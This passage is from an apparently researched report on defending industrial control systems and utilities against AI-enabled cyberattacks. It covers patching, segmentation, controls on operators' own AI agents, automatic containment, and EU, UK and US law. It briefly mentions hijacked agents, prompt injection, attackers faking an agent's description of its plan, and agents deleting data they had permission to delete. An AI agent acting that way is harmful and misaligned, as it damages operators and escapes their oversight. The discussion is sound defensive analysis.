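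Faster patching leaves fewer flaws for AI agents to find. A typical firm may take 10 to 14 days to install a fix, according to *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, a Booz Allen article (Medairy and Turner, 2026). AI is also adding to the work by uncovering more flaws. In Project Glasswing, selected organisations given access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos found roughly 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month. CISA tells operators to fix the most dangerous flaws first and to disconnect or shield equipment they can't fix promptly. The case for patching is strong because so many intruders use known flaws, but there seems to be no public experiment on how much patching reduces an AI agent's chance of success. AISI could test this by repeating Zero Energy with fully updated software.

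CISA also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. A user logs in with a physical key or a phone that responds only to the genuine website, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone or collect a usable login through a fake page. Stolen logins featured in many of the 2026 attacks, and 31% of incidents in that year's SANS survey involved compromised credentials shared between IT and OT. Programs also log in, but they can't use a physical key or phone to do so. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials too.

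Segmentation limits what intruders can reach. SANS, discussing Dragos's findings from 2025, reports that attackers moved quickly to cause harm in unsegmented networks, while similar intrusions in well-segmented ones were slower and easier to notice and manage. This is useful evidence from real cases, but companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them could partly explain the result. A segmented network can still fail, as Booz Allen showed when its agent crossed from IT to the control network in 16 minutes.

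An analysis by the security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). One reason, according to John Strand, who owns a security testing company, is that some old systems are so entangled with the rest of the network that isolating them would cause serious operational problems (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). He thinks the standard advice is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that the people who write it often don't understand plants with such systems.

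Defenders also need records of what happened. CISA asks operators to send logs to a separate, protected system and to watch for sudden bursts of activity. OT operators often have to install monitoring for the first time to do this. Fewer than 10% of OT networks have any, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which covers Dragos's research. Of the cases Dragos responded to in 2025, 30% began with a suspicion, and in most of these nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its advice also fits the problems that investigators had in Ukraine.

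### Rules for operators' own agents

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to expand an agent's access in stages as they learn how it behaves. The table lists the agencies' main measures and the best support for each.

| Measure | How it interrupts or limits an attack | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks only | A hijacked agent can do little damage | Expert judgement |
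| Least privilege | The agent can't carry out orders outside its job | Incidents in which agents deleted data they had permission to delete |
| A separate identity for each agent | Staff can see which agent acted and cut off only that one | Expert judgement |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Investigators can trace what it read and did | Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | A person can refuse a harmful action before it happens | Expert judgement |

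With a separate identity, the water company's maintenance agent would have its own cryptographic key instead of using an engineer's login. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is done. A thief who copied the agent's credential could not use it after the job ended, although someone who hijacked the agent during the job could still misuse it. The experiments on prompt injection also support limiting what an agent can access.

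Human approval is hard to get right. If the agent made 200 requests a day and an engineer spent two minutes on each, checking them would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the engineer would probably start approving requests without reading them. The agencies therefore reserve approval for actions that would be damaging or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and they want people, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. An approver also needs to see more than the agent's description of its plan, because an attacker who controls the agent may control that description too.

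The agencies advise organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, but they also describe how several agents and a human should jointly approve high-stakes actions. They presumably expect some organisations to ignore the first piece of advice. They acknowledge that gaps in current testing methods can make it nearly impossible to confirm that an agent is secure. An agent that passes its tests may therefore still need all of the other restrictions.

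### The principles for AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA published joint principles under which operators should understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, establish who is responsible for it, and keep people and failsafe mechanisms in place. Everything in the document is voluntary.

Its most useful technical advice is that a plant should push data out to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the plant. Suppose a model in the office network predicts when generators will need repair. The plant sends it temperature and vibration readings through a one-way connection, and engineers decide what to do with its predictions. Someone who took over the model could cause an unnecessary repair or hide a developing fault, but could not operate the generator through the connection. Because the connection itself provides this protection, it doesn't depend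 on the model resisting attack. It doesn't stop false readings from the plant from reaching the model.

The principles include a hypothetical assessment of a tool like this by a company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. If a simpler program meets these targets, the company has a reason to reject the tool.

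AI that controls equipment directly needs more protection, because a problem can get worse before an operator notices it. CISA recommends limiting such control when no human is involved, setting safe operating limits, and arranging for the plant to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Experiments give some support to independent limits. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's simulated power networks, a physics check blocked thousands of unsafe switching actions. There is less evidence that human involvement helps, because none of the plant experiments measured whether operators would notice when an AI's recommendation was wrong.

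CISA also warns that technical standards for AI mostly concern IT and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards used for industrial equipment. It recommends testing new systems away from the live plant, first in simulation and then with real hardware. A small water company without spare controllers would probably have to rely on its supplier's tests.

### Automatic containment and human approval

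Constantin reports that the FBI wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. Payments would still need a person's approval. The principles for OT recommend human involvement in critical operations. An operator following both could be unsure whether containment should run automatically when an alarm concerns a computer that controls pumps.

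Medairy and Turner argue for faster defence by describing a test in which an autonomous attacker took full control of a network in six minutes. A conventional security team needed 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval to respond. If both periods began at about the same time, the attacker had full control about 39 minutes before the team had permission to act.

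The test came from research for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers, and the company benefits when customers conclude that their defences are too slow. The article doesn't give the number of runs or describe the network's protections. Real intrusions are often slower. Medairy and Turner cite a Palo Alto Networks analysis in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier. At that speed, a 45-minute response would still finish before the theft if the first alert came within 27 minutes of the break-in.

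Late detection often causes more delay than slow approval. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, compared with more than half in each of the previous two years. If a company notices an intruder after a day and then takes 45 minutes to approve a response, removing the approval step shortens the total time by only 3%. Automatic containment helps most where a company already detects intruders quickly.

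It also has a cost, because some alarms are false. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *B* the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of isolating a healthy system. Acting automatically is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which means that *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that isolating an office laptop by mistake costs £200 and isolating it promptly during a real attack saves £50,000. Automatic isolation pays if more than 0.4% of alarms are real. For a computer that controls pumps, suppose a mistaken isolation costs £250,000 in lost service and damage, and prompt isolation during a real attack saves £500,000. Automatic isolation then pays only if more than a third of alarms are real. If 2% of alarms are real, the company should isolate the laptop automatically but have an operator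 check the pump computer first. Where a sudden stop could injure someone, money is a poor measure and the decision should follow the plant's safety rules.

An attacker who learned how the automatic response worked might trigger it to stop a service. Requiring human approval would not rule out a precautionary shutdown, since people chose to shut down the Colonial Pipeline as a precaution.

The agencies' advice conflicts less than it first appears to. The FBI addressed its notice particularly to organisations with internet-facing applications, customer portals, cloud systems and supplier connections, which are mostly IT. Medairy and Turner do not want to automate everything either. They would let software quarantine suspicious files, have one person confirm that a credential should be revoked, and leave high-risk decisions to people working from a prepared script. On credentials they are more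 cautious than the FBI. CISA's alert recommends that named staff carry out containment steps the organisation has already approved and tested.

A utility could sensibly have its defences automatically contain attacks in the office network, and possibly cut the link between the office and the plant, but leave the plant's equipment under its operators' control. If the plant only sends data out over the link, cutting it means the company loses its maintenance predictions for a while. But if controllers need instructions or a login service from the office, cutting the link could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The company can find out by disconnecting the link during a planned test.

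### Whether plants could run without their computers

SANS asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Only 15% said they fully could, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The remaining 11% presumably said they could not.

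Security executives in a separate SANS survey were much more confident. When SANS asked what would happen if attackers fully compromised the office IT, 38% expected to keep running indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. None expected a halt. SANS did not say how many executives answered. The contrast is less damning than it looks, because a plant can lose its office computers and still have working control systems. But only 14% of the executives reported routine technical testing, and only 58% required emergency exercises to include plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant by hand.

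Manufacturers were similarly confident in a survey by Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control equipment. *Manufacturers Investing in Security, but Not Resilient* (gHale, 2026) reports that 90% believed they could contain an incident and that 46% had suffered one in the past year. The figures don't show whether the companies that had incidents contained them.

In the SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported an incident in their control systems, up from 22% a year earlier, and 72% of the incidents involved some downtime. Nearly a third of the ransomware incidents stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A plant that can run manually for only 48 hours would not get through an outage that long. The survey did not count attacks made with AI separately, so the increase can't be attributed to them.

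Testing recovery plans seems to help, but the evidence is weak. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and included control systems in their wider recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Companies that test may also have more money and staff, which could explain some of the difference. The recovery times are also respondents' own estimates, and Hinton cites research by the data-protection company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned. Only 29% of respondents tested their plans at least once a year, and 16% had never tested them.

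Manual operation also depends on a few experienced people. In the survey, 68% said that losing one or two of them would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk. AI could worsen this dependence, so CISA advises training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own observations.

Seven security vendors, including Dragos and Claroty, sponsored the SANS survey. Several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks, so findings that favour such tools call for caution. The figures on manual operation are more believable, because they don't obviously help any sponsor and a large share of respondents admitted not knowing.

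### Defensive AI and who can afford it

AI has helped defenders most clearly in finding software flaws. Besides the roughly 10,000 that Project Glasswing found, Medairy and Turner report that Microsoft used AI to find and patch more than 500 in a few months. Once a vendor fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems. But a plant that can stop its equipment only twice a year installs the fix much later, and until then attackers can study the published fix to learn what the flaw was.

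AI also speeds up investigations. Booz Allen says that in its own tests, AI cut the time needed to analyse malicious software from as much as ten days to minutes. Security firms that monitor customers' networks say AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Hugging Face saw a similar time saving when it used an open-weight model to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. Except for Hugging Face's, these results come from companies that sell the service. They all measure time saved, not break-ins prevented, and the time saved is useful only if the investigations reach the right conclusions.

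Booz Allen surveyed more than 100 IT and security leaders in the US government, and only 6% said their agencies were fully prepared, with AI defences in use. When asked whether such defences could keep up with AI attacks, 36% said yes, 13% said no and half were unsure. The main obstacles they cited were connecting the tools to existing systems (56%) and doubts about accuracy (52%), while 33% cited budgets.

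Money is probably a bigger obstacle for small utilities than for federal agencies. In the SANS survey, dedicated OT monitoring detected 38% of incidents, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding it. Human operators noticed 20% of incidents, so training them may be a cheaper improvement. AI is still uncommon in this sector's defences and operations. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a survey sponsored by two security vendors.

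Just Security warns that criminals have long preferred "cyber poor" targets, such as local hospitals, schools and small businesses, which can't afford the best defences. It expects automation to make defensive tools cheaper. That would reduce the price of software more than the cost of installing it and responding to its alerts at night. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to American policymakers in November 2026, including better funding for operators with few resources. Its members would sell some of the equipment bought with that money, but these operators do need the funding. Several basic measures, such as removing an unnecessary internet connection, cost little and require no AI.

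### Duties in law

Some of these measures are compulsory. Insane Cyber's summary of the 2025 SANS survey reports that sites under mandatory rules had fewer financial and safety impacts from incidents. The rules may partly explain this, but regulated sites also tend to belong to larger companies with more money for security.

The main laws differ in whom they cover and how quickly an operator must report an incident.

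| Rules | Main organisations covered | First report of a serious incident | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in utilities and road traffic | Two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
| NIS2, an EU directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in energy, transport, water, health and other sectors | 24 hours | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
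| DORA, an EU regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Four hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery | In force since 17 January 2025 |
| US reliability standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | One hour | In force, with new monitoring duties from October 2028 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | 24 hours | Introduced on 12 November 2025 |

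Only the AI Act deals specifically with AI. It treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a dangerous failure could qualify, while an agent that orders spare parts probably would not. This category excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible and protect the systems against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Companies that use these systems must assign trained people to supervise them and must keep the systems' logs for at least six months. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as 2 December 2027, so operators can't rely on the original date without checking the amended text.

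NIS2 requires operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing the measures. Because it is a directive, its details depend on national laws, which most EU countries failed to pass by the deadline. DORA applies directly to financial firms and requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. These duties cover AI services as they do other software. They also address whether firms could switch suppliers, which the Financial Stability Board found authorities had barely examined.

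In the United States, the grid's reliability standards set detailed duties on access, segmentation and recovery. Operators must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install them or plan another protection. That timetable suits equipment that is hard to stop, but is very slow compared with an intrusion that takes three hours. Operators have until October 2028 to start monitoring traffic inside the networks of their main control centres, and until October 2030 at other covered sites. The standards don't apply to most local distribution lines or to water companies.

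The British bill would extend rules from 2018 to companies that manage other firms' IT and let regulators designate critical suppliers. The attack on ConnectWise shows why these changes matter. Later regulations would set much of the detail.

### When a supplier's model fails

Suppose the water company buys a model to predict pump failures, the supplier updates it, and the new version misses a fault that leaves a town without water. Regulators would normally look first to the water company, because it has the duty to provide the service. DORA makes this explicit for financial firms, which remain fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they outsource work.

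The company may recover some of its losses from the supplier, depending on the contract. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, if the company paid £100,000 a year and lost £5 million, it would bear £4.9 million itself. It could negotiate a higher limit, though a small utility has little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

People who are injured or whose property is damaged may have a separate claim under a revised EU directive on product liability, which treats software, including AI, as a product. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still show that a defect caused the harm. Courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not cover the water company's own business losses.

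Under the AI Act, an operator that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system by changing its intended purpose also becomes the provider of that system and takes on the supplier's duties. If the water company connected an ordinary chatbot to its pressure-safety controls, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements itself.

Because the law leaves so much to contracts, CISA advises operators to settle these questions before buying. It recommends requiring vendors to disclose the AI in their products and where the models run, and to warn customers on discovering that a model can give improper advice or act inappropriately. Operators should also control whether their data trains the vendor's models and be able to switch AI features off. ASD's ACSC asks organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies. An organisation can use such a policy to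 name the manager responsible for an agent, but not to transfer a legal duty to someone else.

Compensation also arrives too late to keep a service running. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* describes how a Collins Aerospace software failure in 2025 caused weeks of flight cancellations and delays. It recommends quick recovery or manual alternatives for critical systems that third parties run. Replacing a supplier can take much longer. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58% of respondents to the SANS survey would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year, and 70% would need one to five years to switch to another.
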